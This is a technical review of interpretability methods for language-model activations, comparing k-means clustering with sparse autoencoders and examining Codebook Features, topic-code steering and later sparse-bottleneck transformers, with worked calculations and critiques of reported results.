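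The choice of definition can change the score substantially. Suppose two activations lie at squared distances of 1 and 100 from the mean, and their reconstructions have squared errors of 0.5 and 10. The conventional score is 1 − 10.5/101, or 90 per cent. The benchmark's score is the average of 50 and 90 per cent for the two activations, or 70 per cent. When Heimersheim rescored everything by the conventional definition, the better SAEs scored higher than k-means. The corrected post treats the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

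Engels ran a similar check on GPT-2 with 3,072 centroids. K-means explained about 87 per cent of the variance, and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95 per cent. He had the impression that an SAE needed only about four active latents to match k-means. This was a quick test, and he advised readers to treat the results with caution.

### Why one centroid explains so much

Heimersheim also tried k-means on random data and got 70 to 85 per cent, close to the scores for real activations. This result is tentative, since Heimersheim had not checked the code and told readers not to trust it. It can't be right for Gaussian data that vary equally in all 512 directions. Choosing one of 16,384 centroids conveys 14 bits, and by Shannon's rate-distortion theory, 14 bits can explain at most

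1 − 2^(−2 × 14 / 512) = 3.7 per cent

of the variance of such data. A score of 70 to 85 per cent is plausible only if the random data varied mostly along a few directions.

Real activations can vary mostly along one direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Delisle and Tan found that the first direction accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. A few dozen centroids spaced along it would capture nearly all of that 82 per cent, whatever the other 511 directions contained.

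A second set of runs by Heimersheim suggests that k-means reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly. These runs kept each activation's exact coordinates along the first few principal components and used k-means only for the rest. Keeping only the first coordinate exact raised the layer 3 score from 85.7 to just 86.0 per cent. Outside the dominant direction, k-means explained only about 21 per cent of the variance with 4,096 centroids and 30 per cent with 16,384.

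### Power diagrams and local directions

K-means and SAEs both divide activation space into cells, but k-means is piecewise constant, while an SAE is piecewise affine, with a linear formula plus a constant in each cell. Budd and colleagues also proved that the cells of a TopK SAE form a power diagram, a generalisation of the nearest-code cells of k-means. In a power diagram, each centre μᵢ has a weight αᵢ, and an activation x belongs to the centre with the smallest value of

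‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ

A larger weight makes a cell bigger. If all the weights are equal, each activation belongs to its nearest centre.

The proof is short when only one latent is active at a time. The SAE then picks the latent with the largest value of wᵢ·x + aᵢ, where wᵢ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix and aᵢ is its offset. If we take wᵢ as the centre and 2aᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖² as the weight, the weighted distance becomes

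‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ·x + aᵢ)

Since ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, the latent with the smallest weighted distance is the one with the largest wᵢ·x + aᵢ. To reproduce the cells of k-means, we set each wᵢ to a code cᵢ and each aᵢ to −‖cᵢ‖²/2, which makes all the weights in the distance zero. For the activation (3, 0.5) and the codes (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the values are 4, −6 and 3, so the SAE selects (4, 0), the nearest code.

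With k active latents, each cell's centre is the mean of the encoder rows of its active latents. An SAE that uses 32 of 16,384 latents has more than 10⁹⁹ possible cells, but they can't be shaped independently, because the same 16,384 encoder rows and offsets determine them all. In an example from Budd and colleagues, four latents with two active at a time produce six cells, but no choice of encoder rows puts the six centres at the corners of a regular hexagon.

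Budd and colleagues also derived the formula for the most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder, which fits separate directions inside each cell. It is the cell's mean plus a local PCA:

x̂ = x̄ᵢ + the sum, over the directions ξ kept in cell i, of (ξ·(x − x̄ᵢ)) ξ

Here x̄ᵢ is the mean of cell i, and the ξ's are the directions along which activations in that cell vary most. If each number in the description adds a penalty of λ, a direction is worth keeping only when the variance along it exceeds λ. Cells whose activations vary in more ways therefore get more directions.

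Unlike an SAE, this autoencoder does not share one dictionary of directions across cells. Suppose the first local direction separates singular from plural in a cell of animal names, and polite from casual in a cell of greetings. We then can't interpret a value of 2 along "the first direction" without knowing the cell. With 1,000 cells and five directions in each, a researcher would have to label 5,000 directions, and no label would carry over to another cell. A shared dictionary avoids this problem, though a shared latent may still not have a single meaning.

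The similarity to k-means also suggests another way to train SAEs. K-means alternates between assigning activations to clusters and recomputing the means. Similarly, Budd and colleagues alternate between taking gradient steps on the encoder, which determines the cells, and solving exactly for the least-squares decoder. On handwritten digits and Gemma-2-2B activations, their method worked better than ordinary training when training data were scarce.

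### The same comparison in bits

The SAE records more information relative to k-means than the ratio of 32 latents to one centroid suggests. Naming one of 16,384 centroids takes 14 bits. Naming 32 of 16,384 latents takes log₂ (16,384 choose 32), or about 330 bits, and recording their strengths at 8 bits each adds 256. The total of about 586 bits is 42 times the k-means figure. In Engels's GPT-2 check, k-means with 3,072 centroids used about 12 bits per activation, and the SAE used about 509 if it had the same number of latents.

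The table shows this comparison for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The first five rows are Heimersheim's results, and the last row is for an SAE from Delisle and Tan. The bit counts include 8 bits for each coordinate or strength. The last column gives the variance explained outside the dominant direction. For the first five rows, this is an estimate that assumes perfect reconstruction along that direction.

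| Description of an activation | Bits | Variance explained | Outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4,096 centroids | 12 | 85.7% | 21% |
| 1 of 16,384 centroids | 14 | 87.4% | 30% |
| 50 principal components and a centroid | 414 | 93.2% | 62% |
| 100 principal components and a centroid | 814 | 95.0% | 72% |
| 200 principal components and a centroid | 1,614 | 97.0% | 84% |
| SAE with 64 of 2,048 latents | 919 | 98.0% | 89% |

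The two experiments used different texts, but this probably matters little. Delisle and Tan also tested PCA with 64 components plus the dominant one, and it scored 66 per cent, which is between the table's scores for 50 and 100 components.

The SAE explains more than PCA does with 200 components and uses a little over half the bits, so its advantage doesn't come just from using more information. Part of it comes from being able to use different latents for each token. When Delisle and Tan let PCA use the 64 largest coordinates for each token, its score rose from 66 to 79 per cent, still well below the SAE's.

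K-means, on the other hand, explains a lot of the variance with very few bits, but it needs a large codebook. In layer 3, going from 4,096 to 16,384 centroids added two bits per activation and reduced the unexplained variance by 12 per cent. If each further two bits did the same, k-means would explain 95 per cent of the variance at about 28 bits, compared with 814 for PCA and a centroid. But it would need roughly 360 million centroids, which together contain over 2,000 times as many numbers as the model has parameters. It would probably need even more, since the gains are likely to shrink as the codebook grows.

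### Choosing the shortest description

The rule by which Ayonrinde and colleagues choose between SAEs, MDL-SAE, applies the minimum description length principle. A researcher sets a tolerable error, trains SAEs of various sizes that meet it, rounds their strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows and picks the SAE that needs the fewest bits. Their figure of 1,405 bits for a GPT-2 SAE comes from a simple upper bound on the number of bits per activation:

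L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of latents and B is the number of bits per strength. The bound leaves out the dictionary itself, whose cost becomes negligible when spread over enough activations. That would not be true of a codebook with 360 million centroids unless the number of activations were far larger still.

Ayonrinde and colleagues considered an extreme form of clustering, with a separate code for every possible passage of 128 tokens, but did not test k-means. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so naming the code takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. They report 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits of precision where their formula adds them. The GPT-2 SAE still gives the shorter description, but by much less than they report, and unlike the extreme codebook, it loses some of the variance.

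Real text is also far more predictable than a random string of tokens. In a test by Delisle and Tan, GPT-2's loss on ordinary text was equivalent to 5.7 bits per token, so a passage of 128 tokens takes about 730 bits to transmit. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 could then recompute every activation in the passage exactly. The text therefore describes all these activations in fewer bits than the SAE's bound for a single activation, but it doesn't explain how the model represents the text.

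For this reason, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require "independent additivity": a reader can understand each latent separately and combine the explanations. K-means meets this requirement trivially because it uses only one code at a time, but each combination of properties then needs its own code.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study how making descriptions short and accurate can conflict with making them readable. They measure rate as the average number of active latents, not in bits, and distortion as mean squared error. They measure polysemanticity as the average over all latents of 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between a latent's direction and that of the closest true concept. A latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

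They show that requiring lower polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion, and that it makes them worse whenever the best unrestricted SAE mixes concepts. This happens when concepts often occur together. If a text that mentions salt nearly always mentions pepper, one latent for both saves an active latent and adds little error. In a simplified model, where concepts are perpendicular and have strength 1, an SAE with separate latents for separate concepts satisfies

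rate + distortion = the average number of concepts present

If three concepts are present in 30, 20 and 10 per cent of activations, the sum of rate and distortion is 0.6. Leaving out the rarest concept gives a rate of 0.5 and a distortion of 0.1, so the sum stays the same. An SAE can get the sum below 0.6 only by mixing concepts.

K-means is the extreme case of this mixing. Its rate is always 1, and enough centroids can make its distortion as low as we like, but a centroid that represents a combination of m equally strong concepts has a polysemanticity of 1 − 1/m. Nobody can compute this score for a real language model because the model's true concepts are unknown. Mencattini and colleagues tested whether existing interpretability scores for Gemma and GPT-2 SAEs behaved as a measure of polysemanticity should. None clearly did, and automated interpretability did worse than much simpler measures.

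### Do clusters or latents match concepts better?

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared how well clusters and SAE latents detect concepts. The clustering method processes activations one at a time. Each activation joins the region of the nearest stored example if it is close enough, and otherwise starts a new region. For each of 500 concepts, Rumbelow picked the region that best separated training texts with and without the concept. On new texts, these regions had an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE latents chosen the same way and 0.946 for linear probes. The clustering used about 1,100 times fewer tokens than the SAE's training. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents, which should have favoured the SAE.

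However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.931, so the test may mostly measure vocabulary. The test also scored each text by its similarity to a region's mean, which treats the region as a direction with a strength rather than a discrete code.

Rumbelow also tested probes that used only the region assignments. With 203 regions, or 7.7 bits per token, these probes classified texts with 78.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.9 per cent for probes on the full activations. With 20,295 regions, the region probes reached 90.5 per cent of the accuracy of the full-activation probes. These percentages make the codes look somewhat better than they are, because guessing alone gets many answers right.

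The post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* reports a larger advantage for clusters. A language model had to tell 20 passages from one cluster or latent apart from 20 passages from different ones. It succeeded about 97 per cent of the time for k-means clusters from Qwen2.5-7B and 79 per cent for SAE latents. The post acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. With 64 clusters, the 20 passages were the closest matches among about 161,000 candidates, while each SAE latent had only about 39 candidates. Many of the SAE passages therefore activated their latent only weakly.

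### Clusters or sums of features

We can't determine from a high explained-variance score whether activations are clusters or sums, because the same data can be both. Suppose activations have two independent yes-or-no properties, with directions (4, 0) and (0, 4). They then take only four values: (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). K-means with four centroids and an SAE with two latents both explain all the variance, and both need two bits to encode each activation.

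Testing on new combinations would distinguish the two descriptions. If (4, 4) never occurs in the training data, k-means has no centroid for it and assigns it to (4, 0) or (0, 4), with a squared error of 16. The SAE reconstructs it exactly from the two latents it has already learned. Heimersheim's comparison did not hold out combinations in this way.

The number of clusters found also depends on how fine the threshold is. Rumbelow gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "40 (blue) red", with three possible colours. A coarse threshold produced three regions, one for each final colour, and a finer one produced six, one for each ordered pair. With three regions, the second-nearest region always matched the colour in brackets. The distances therefore contained information that is lost when only the nearest code is kept, but this does not show that the activation was a sum of two colours.

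Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial activations that a high reconstruction score also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, even when the data are sums of features. Two SAEs with the same score can also have different latents. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points, and the SAEs explained about 99.6 per cent of the variance. But of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions, an average of 47 had no close match in another run. Many different sets of latents can reconstruct the dominant direction in the activations equally well. When they removed that direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top latents recurred across runs in the models that had shown the problem.

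Low scores are easier to interpret. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M, k-means leaves about 70 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so an activation's assignment to one of 16,384 clusters is far from a complete description of it. The SAE explains more variance than PCA at a similar number of bits, which suggests that much of the remainder has sparse structure. The variance scores don't show whether that structure consists of features shared across the whole space or local variation within clusters.

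## Codebook Features: a discrete bottleneck inside a language model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks into a pretrained transformer, pass on only the selected codes, and train the network further so that it learns to work with them. K-means and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by contrast, describe a network without requiring it to use their codes.

### Summing codes without weights

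The codebook layer measures how closely an activation a points in the same direction as each code cᵢ, using the cosine similarity

sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

It then replaces a with the unweighted sum of the k most similar codes. Codebooks usually have 10,000 codes, and k ranges from 1 to 128.

For the activation (3, 0.5) and the codes (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) from the earlier examples, the similarities are 0.99, 0.16 and 0.81. With k = 1, the layer outputs (4, 0). With k = 2, it outputs (4, 0) + (2, 2) = (6, 2), which is a much worse reconstruction because the codes are too long to add together. If training halves the length of both codes, the layer still selects them, and their sum is (3, 1), with a squared error of 0.25. The activation (12, 2) points the same way as (3, 0.5) and produces the same output, so the layer discards the activation's length.

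An SAE selects latents by dot product, which does depend on length. Quirke and colleagues also point out that a codebook, unlike an SAE, uses the same vector to detect and write a code and has no offsets.

Tamkin and colleagues use codebooks to replace the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, or both. Each attention layer has several heads, which separately gather information from other token positions. A codebook replaces each head's output before the network adds it to the residual stream. The residual stream itself stays unquantized because deep networks are hard to train without one.

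Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_LM + λ × MSE(C(x), sg(x))

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second term is the mean squared error between the codebook's input x and its output C(x), and λ is 1. This term is needed because cosine similarity ignores length, so the codes could otherwise grow until training became unstable. The stop-gradient, sg, makes the second term update only the codes, moving them towards the activations. A VQ-VAE also moves the activations towards the codes, but Tamkin and colleagues found that the stop-gradient was important for preserving the network's abilities. The prediction loss trains the selected codes and the rest of the network, using the straight-through estimator to carry gradients past the lookup.

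### A state machine with known features

The first test uses artificial data, whose features are known in advance. Tamkin and colleagues built a state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state is equally likely to lead to any of ten others, which were chosen at random beforehand. A training sequence lists 64 consecutive states as separate digits, so 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, the network has to combine earlier digits into a state and know which states can follow it.

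The network has four layers, each with four heads, and 128-dimensional activations. The table shows its loss and how often it moved to a permitted state when generating sequences. A state chosen at random would be permitted 10 per cent of the time.

| Codebooks | Loss | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention only, k = 1 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 1 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
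| Attention and MLP, k = 4 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 16 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 128 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

The analysis of individual codes uses the third model, which does worst. More than a third of its transitions are invalid, although its loss looks tolerable. The loss can't fall much below 1.15 for any model, because choosing among ten equally likely states adds ln 10 = 2.30 to the loss, spread over two digits. The loss rose from about 0.03 above that minimum to about 0.12 above it.

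The drop apparently occurs because the network had trouble learning to compute with one fixed vector per component. That vector could in principle convey everything the network needed, since identifying one of 100 states takes 6.6 bits and a single choice from 10,000 codes can carry 13.3.

In this model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that were active on the second digit of one particular state. For example, code 2543 in the third MLP layer was active on the 0 of state 40. Other codes were active on a particular combination of a state and the first digit of the next state. There are 686 such combinations, because each state's ten successors begin with about seven different digits on average. An MLP output has only 128 coordinates, too few for each state and each combination to have its own.

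Codebook Features then used the state codes as classifiers. Precision is the share of a classifier's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it detects. For each state, the paper compared the code with the neuron that had the highest precision at the same recall. Average precision was 97.1 per cent for the codes and 70.5 per cent for the neurons. This shows that codes are easier to read than neurons, but single neurons are a weak baseline if the network uses superposition. A linear probe, which could combine all 128 coordinates, would be a fairer comparison for testing whether the codebook had made the states easier to find.

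Some codes also stood for several states. The share of codes that responded to only one state was very high in the early layers and fell towards the output. States that shared a code tended to have similar next-digit predictions, which suggests that the later layers drop distinctions that no longer affect them. A code that stands for several states can therefore still have a clear role in the output.

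### Swapping one state for another

To test whether the network used the codes, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active state codes with those for a different state and ran the rest of the network. They measured the distance between the resulting predicted probabilities and those for the new state, averaged over 500 random pairs of states. Swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction most of the way to the new state's prediction. Swapping the codes that represent a state plus a digit made the two predictions almost identical.

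Changing a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect, as did changing all the attention layers. The network evidently stores the state in several MLP layers, so finding one code for state 40 does not identify every place where the network stores it.

The experiment shows that the codes causally affect the model's predictions, but the design makes a large effect likely. With k = 1, a code is the entire output of its MLP, so swapping it replaces everything the MLP contributes at that position. Copying the full MLP outputs from another run of an ordinary network would probably redirect the prediction too. A codebook lets the researcher pick the replacement from a labelled list without having to find another run to copy from.

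### Dead codes

This model used only 13,855 of its 200,000 codes, or 7 per cent, on an evaluation set of about 1.3 million tokens.

| Layer | Active codes in the four heads | Active codes in the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 45, 41, 49 | 11 |
| 2 | 293, 367, 657, 460 | 1,027 |
| 3 | 1,482, 3,071, 1,103, 1,499 | 943 |
| 4 | 690, 282, 315, 1,233 | 247 |

The first MLP uses only 11 codes because it has few distinct inputs, not because its codebook collapsed. This network runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. The data contain ten digits, and each code in this layer responds to a different token, so more codes would be redundant.

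In the later layers, most of the codebook ended up unused, yet starting with a smaller one reduced accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the extra codes help during training. This could be because starting with more codes gives more of them a chance to lie near the activations, as the work on codebook collapse would suggest.

### Codebooks in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also converted two language models. One has a single layer and 21 million parameters, and writes simple children's stories like those in the TinyStories dataset. The other is the 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. The table shows results for the larger model and for an ordinary Pythia model with 160 million parameters trained on the same articles.

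| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410M, attention, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP, 16 groups, k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, MLP, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |

The main model for the analysis has attention codebooks with k = 8. Its loss is 0.33 higher than the original model's, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the correct next token is 28 per cent lower. The codebooks thus reduce performance about as much as switching to a model with two fifths of the parameters. Tamkin and colleagues call the degradation modest, a description that suits the story model better. That model's loss was 1.57 after ordinary further training, 1.66 with attention codebooks, and 1.57 with MLP codebooks with k = 100.

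The state machine also gives a reason for caution about average scores, because a 0.09 increase in its loss accompanied the disappearance of a third of the valid transitions. Text has no list of valid transitions to check against, so a similar failure on particular kinds of sentence would be harder to notice.

Grouped codebooks are meant to improve the MLP version, which gained little from raising k. The layer cuts each MLP output of 1,024 numbers into 16 chunks of 64 and looks up each chunk in its own smaller codebook. Loss fell from 3.03 to 2.57 and accuracy rose by 6 percentage points. But the grouped model also used a learning rate ten times higher for its codes, which by itself improved accuracy by 4 to 5 per cent. If those are percentage points, the higher learning rate could account for most of the gain. Each code describes only a sixteenth of the MLP output, so a researcher may need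 to read several codes together to identify one concept.

Codebooks make the model larger and slower. With one codebook for each of 16 heads in 24 layers, the main model has 384 codebooks and 3.84 million codes. Each code has 64 numbers, so the codebooks add about 246 million parameters. A straightforward implementation generated text 69 per cent more slowly than the original model. FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, reduced the slowdown to 51 per cent.

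### What the codes respond to

In the Wikipedia model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months after a preposition, years in the 2000s, names beginning with B and units of area. The story model had codes for fighting, negative emotions and fire. A code is not always active on the word one would expect. The fighting code could be active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. Someone who read only the words on which a code is active could therefore miss the concept.

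They also wrote text-search patterns for some of the concepts and tested how well codes and neurons matched them. The codes' average precision was more than 30 per cent higher than the neurons'. The test favours the codes, because they first selected codes that looked interpretable and then wrote patterns to fit them. They acknowledge this bias but note that they searched the whole network for the best competing neuron.

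Most codes in the single-layer models had an understandable meaning, but many in the larger model did not. A Stanford AI Lab post about the work also describes many of the larger model's codes as uninterpretable at a glance, but leaves open whether more human effort would find a meaning. Neither the paper nor the post gives the proportion of interpretable codes, so the examples show that such codes exist but not how much of the model they explain.

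### Steering with topic codes

Tamkin and colleagues found topic codes by looking for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in a passage, then choosing the relevant ones by hand. They switched these codes on at every token of the prompt and the generated text. In one version of the test, they replaced the least similar of the eight active codes in a head with a topic code, and in another they replaced all eight with copies of it. They used a simple word search to check whether the text mentioned the topic.

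| Topic (Wikipedia model) | No steering | One code per topic code | All eight codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The interventions were small relative to the network. To steer the model towards video games, Tamkin and colleagues used 18 topic codes in four of the 384 heads, while 3,072 codes are in use at each token. The model then continued the prompt "The war was fought" with a passage about the release of a game. The effect was stronger in the story model, where replacing one code for each topic code raised the share of outputs mentioning fire from 2.5 to 100 per cent and dragons from 2.5 to 65 per cent. In the ICML 2024 conference version of the paper, they also steer the gender of pronouns.

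All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the increase for films in the single-code test is from 11 to 17 texts, which could be due to chance. The measure also counts mentions whether or not the text makes sense. A story about a boy who felt like a "fireman" counts as mentioning fire, and Tamkin and colleagues describe the steered stories as often incoherent.

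The strongest results weaken one argument for discrete codes, that the user doesn't have to choose a strength. These results came from using eight copies of the same code, whereas the codebook normally selects eight different ones. The copies add up to a vector eight times as long as the code, which the codebook could never produce by itself. For football, this change raised the success rate from 47.5 to 95 per cent. The user still chooses between a weak and a strong version of the intervention, as with an ordinary steering vector.

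### How tight the bottleneck is

Tamkin and colleagues say in a summary for the research organisation FAR AI that the bottleneck can shrink the information in an activation more than a hundredfold while usually reducing accuracy by less than 5 per cent. The hundredfold figure fits a single codebook applied to a whole vector of 1,024 numbers, where selecting eight of 10,000 codes reduces 16,384 bits to 91.

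The main language model instead has 16 heads in each layer, and each head selects its own eight codes, so a layer can transmit 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits. A head's output has only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits at the same precision, so the actual reduction is about 11-fold, both for one head and for the layer. With k = 64, a layer can transmit about 8,900 bits, more than half of the 16,384 bits in its heads' original outputs. The MLP version with k = 100 has a tighter limit of 804 bits per layer, which may partly explain why it performs so much worse.

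The codes also replace only part of what passes from one layer to the next. In the model with attention codebooks, the MLPs still add unquantized vectors to the residual stream, which also carries everything from earlier layers. A list of the codes active in layer 12 therefore leaves out most of what layer 13 receives.

However, all information that moves between token positions passes through the codes, because only attention moves it and each head's output consists entirely of codes. One could compute a position's residual stream exactly from its token and all the codes it has received so far, because the MLPs add no outside information. But this requires the full set of codes, which by the last layer takes up to 24 × 1,456 = 34,944 bits, more than twice as many as the residual vector itself. The MLPs' calculations also remain as hard to read as before.

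The small state-machine model with codebooks on both attention and MLPs comes closest to a fully discrete network, because only the current token's embedding enters the residual stream without passing through a codebook. With k = 1, this model lost a third of its valid transitions. Tamkin and colleagues report no 410-million-parameter model with codebooks on both attention and MLPs.

### What happens without retraining

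Tamkin and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes parts of the training method to see which ones matter. They compared full training with training from random weights and with two versions that froze the network and trained only the codebooks. The figures below, all with attention codebooks, show next-token accuracy for the language models and valid transitions for the state machine.

| Model | Full training | Random start | Frozen network, prediction loss | Frozen network, reconstruction loss |
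|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 layer | 57.9% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 51.7% |
| State machine, 4 layers | 96.4% | 52.4% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
| WikiText, 24 layers | 46.2% | 38.5% | 31.2% | 28.4% |

The last column resembles a post hoc method, because the codes are trained only to reconstruct the activations of an unchanged network. In the Wikipedia model, accuracy was 28.4 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent when the network was also trained. Training the codes to improve predictions raised accuracy by only 3 points while the rest of the network stayed frozen. Most of the performance of Codebook Features therefore depends on changing the network to suit the codes.

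This test is harder than most tests of post hoc methods because it inserts 384 codebooks at once, so errors from early layers change the activations that later codebooks receive. Researchers usually test an SAE in one layer, with everything before it unchanged. In the story model, which has one layer, codebooks trained for reconstruction lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points from the original model's 56.2 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues also didn't tune each version exhaustively, so a better post hoc codebook may be possible.

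The comparison with a randomly initialized model is also uneven for Wikipedia, because that model trained on only about 490 million tokens, while the fully trained version had already learned from a much larger collection of text. The result does show that converting an existing model gives a better network than starting from random weights, for the same small amount of further training.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers later evidence that adapting the network helps. It inserts a finished SAE into the language model and trains a small correction to the model's weights. On Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, this closed 30 to 55 per cent of the gap in prediction loss. An SAE is a looser bottleneck than a codebook because its features have real-valued strengths, but adapting the network to the SAE's reconstructions still improved its text prediction.

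### The cost of studying a different network

The retrained network may work differently from the original. If a company studies a codebook version of its model to learn why the original gave harmful advice, that version may give different advice, or reach the same advice in a different way. The steering and swapping experiments show what the codes do in the retrained network, so any claim about the original needs a separate test on that model.

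The difficulty disappears if people use the codebook model itself, but they must then accept its lower accuracy and speed. This could be reasonable for a small model that detects one kind of event. For a general assistant, it is a poor choice if a smaller ordinary model predicts text equally well, unless the readable codes are useful enough to justify the larger model.

Low-rank adaptation is a compromise because it changes the weights only in a limited way. It can still alter behaviour, and 45 to 70 per cent of the loss gap remained.

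### The case for features as points

Tamkin and colleagues give three reasons for preferring codes, which are either on or off, to directions with a variable strength. The first is that one direction can carry several features. Suppose a later layer computes three scores from a strength x:

x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7

The first score is the highest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. So the network can use low, medium and high values of the same direction for three unrelated purposes. A single code is either present or absent, so it can't be used this way.

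Variable strengths are also ambiguous, because a higher value could mean that the network has stronger evidence for a feature or that the feature itself is more intense, as with "pleased" and "overjoyed". The third argument is that an SAE trained with an L1 penalty may leave many latents slightly active, and these can carry information that a researcher overlooks. Inactive codes, by contrast, contribute exactly zero. This argument is weaker against newer SAEs, since TopK also sets every unselected latent to zero, although the selected ones can still be weak.

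One objection is that the network might express a feature through a combination of codes. For example, codes 1 and 2 together could mean happiness and codes 1 and 3 together could mean cars, so code 1 would have no meaning of its own. Tamkin and colleagues reply that cosine similarity is too simple a rule to select complicated combinations easily, and that SAEs face the same problem. This reply is only partly convincing because, although the rule is simple, the earlier layers are also trained and can learn to produce whatever activation selects a useful pair.

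The opposite problem, several features sharing one code, did occur in the paper's experiments. The paper suggests using larger codebooks or letting k vary between tokens, but leaves open whether either would solve it. As in a TopK SAE, k is the same for every token, so some codes may be active only to bring the total to k.

Tamkin and colleagues share the concern that on-or-off codes suit gradual properties poorly. A network could use separate codes for different levels of sentiment, or switch on more codes when the sentiment is stronger. Either way, the researcher has to recognise that several codes belong to one scale, which brings back the ambiguity in another form. They also point to the models' good predictions as evidence that the restriction is workable. That is a fair point for the story model, but the restriction made the larger model's predictions substantially worse.

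Later experiments with binary latents partly support both sides. Quirke and colleagues found that removing activation strengths from SAE-like models made most latents clearer but produced a few that were unreadable and activated very often. They also tested how well small sets of latents could detect known concepts. After further training, binary latents scored higher than ordinary ones in three of the four layers tested (67.8 against 60.4 in one of them) and lower in the first layer. They propose mixing binary and continuous latents, which seems more natural than forcing every concept into the same form.

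### Follow-ups at larger scale

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) address the compute and memory that bottlenecks require. They train transformers of about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters with a sparse bottleneck before every MLP. With an ordinary learned dictionary in each layer, the larger model trained 3.15 times slower per token than one without bottlenecks, and its total parameter count rose to 4.5 billion. A version with a larger dictionary ran out of memory.

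The layer calculates the dictionary's directions instead of learning and storing them. Each direction has an index number, and each of its d coordinates is either +1/√d or −1/√d. Each coordinate has a fixed subset of the index's binary digits, and its sign is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. For instance, index 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate whose subset is the first and last digits has two ones and a positive sign. The rule for choosing subsets guarantees that any two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.05 in the larger model. The layer also finds active features faster by first scoring a small set of features and then considering only those linked to the best ones.

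This works because the rest of the network can adapt. A post hoc method has to find the directions that a frozen network already uses, while a network trained with a bottleneck can learn to use almost any well-spread set of directions. Mack and colleagues still needed 6.7 to 9.4 times as many training tokens to match the loss of an ordinary model. Processing was also slower, so training took 8 to 14 times as long.

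Compared with features from SAEs fitted to ordinary models of similar loss, the built-in features were slightly better at detecting known concepts (0.802 against 0.786 for TopK SAEs) and showed almost no feature absorption. But their automated interpretability scores were lower (0.796 against 0.859), so being part of the network's computation didn't make the features easier for a language model to describe.

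Mack and colleagues keep a strength for each feature, and it can be negative. They found that the positive and negative values of the same feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, which is the first problem Tamkin and colleagues raised about directions. Mack and colleagues avoid this problem without giving up strengths by counting the two signs as separate features. Their bottleneck covers everything that enters an MLP, but attention can still read the unrestricted residual stream. When they placed the bottleneck before attention, the loss was similar but the features were less interpretable.

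Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, avoid a separate dictionary by training a model from scratch to keep only the 64 largest coordinates of the hidden state in all but the last two layers. They phase this restriction in over the first fifth of training. In their largest model, with 24 layers and 2,048 coordinates, perplexity on unseen text rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so the loss rose by 0.22. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64.1 to 32.6 per cent, although Takahashi and colleagues say that accuracy on tasks other than text prediction differed by just a few points.

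*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) restricts the connections between units instead of the activations. Mack and colleagues estimate that such models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as ordinary ones. Barez and colleagues report that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is still difficult.

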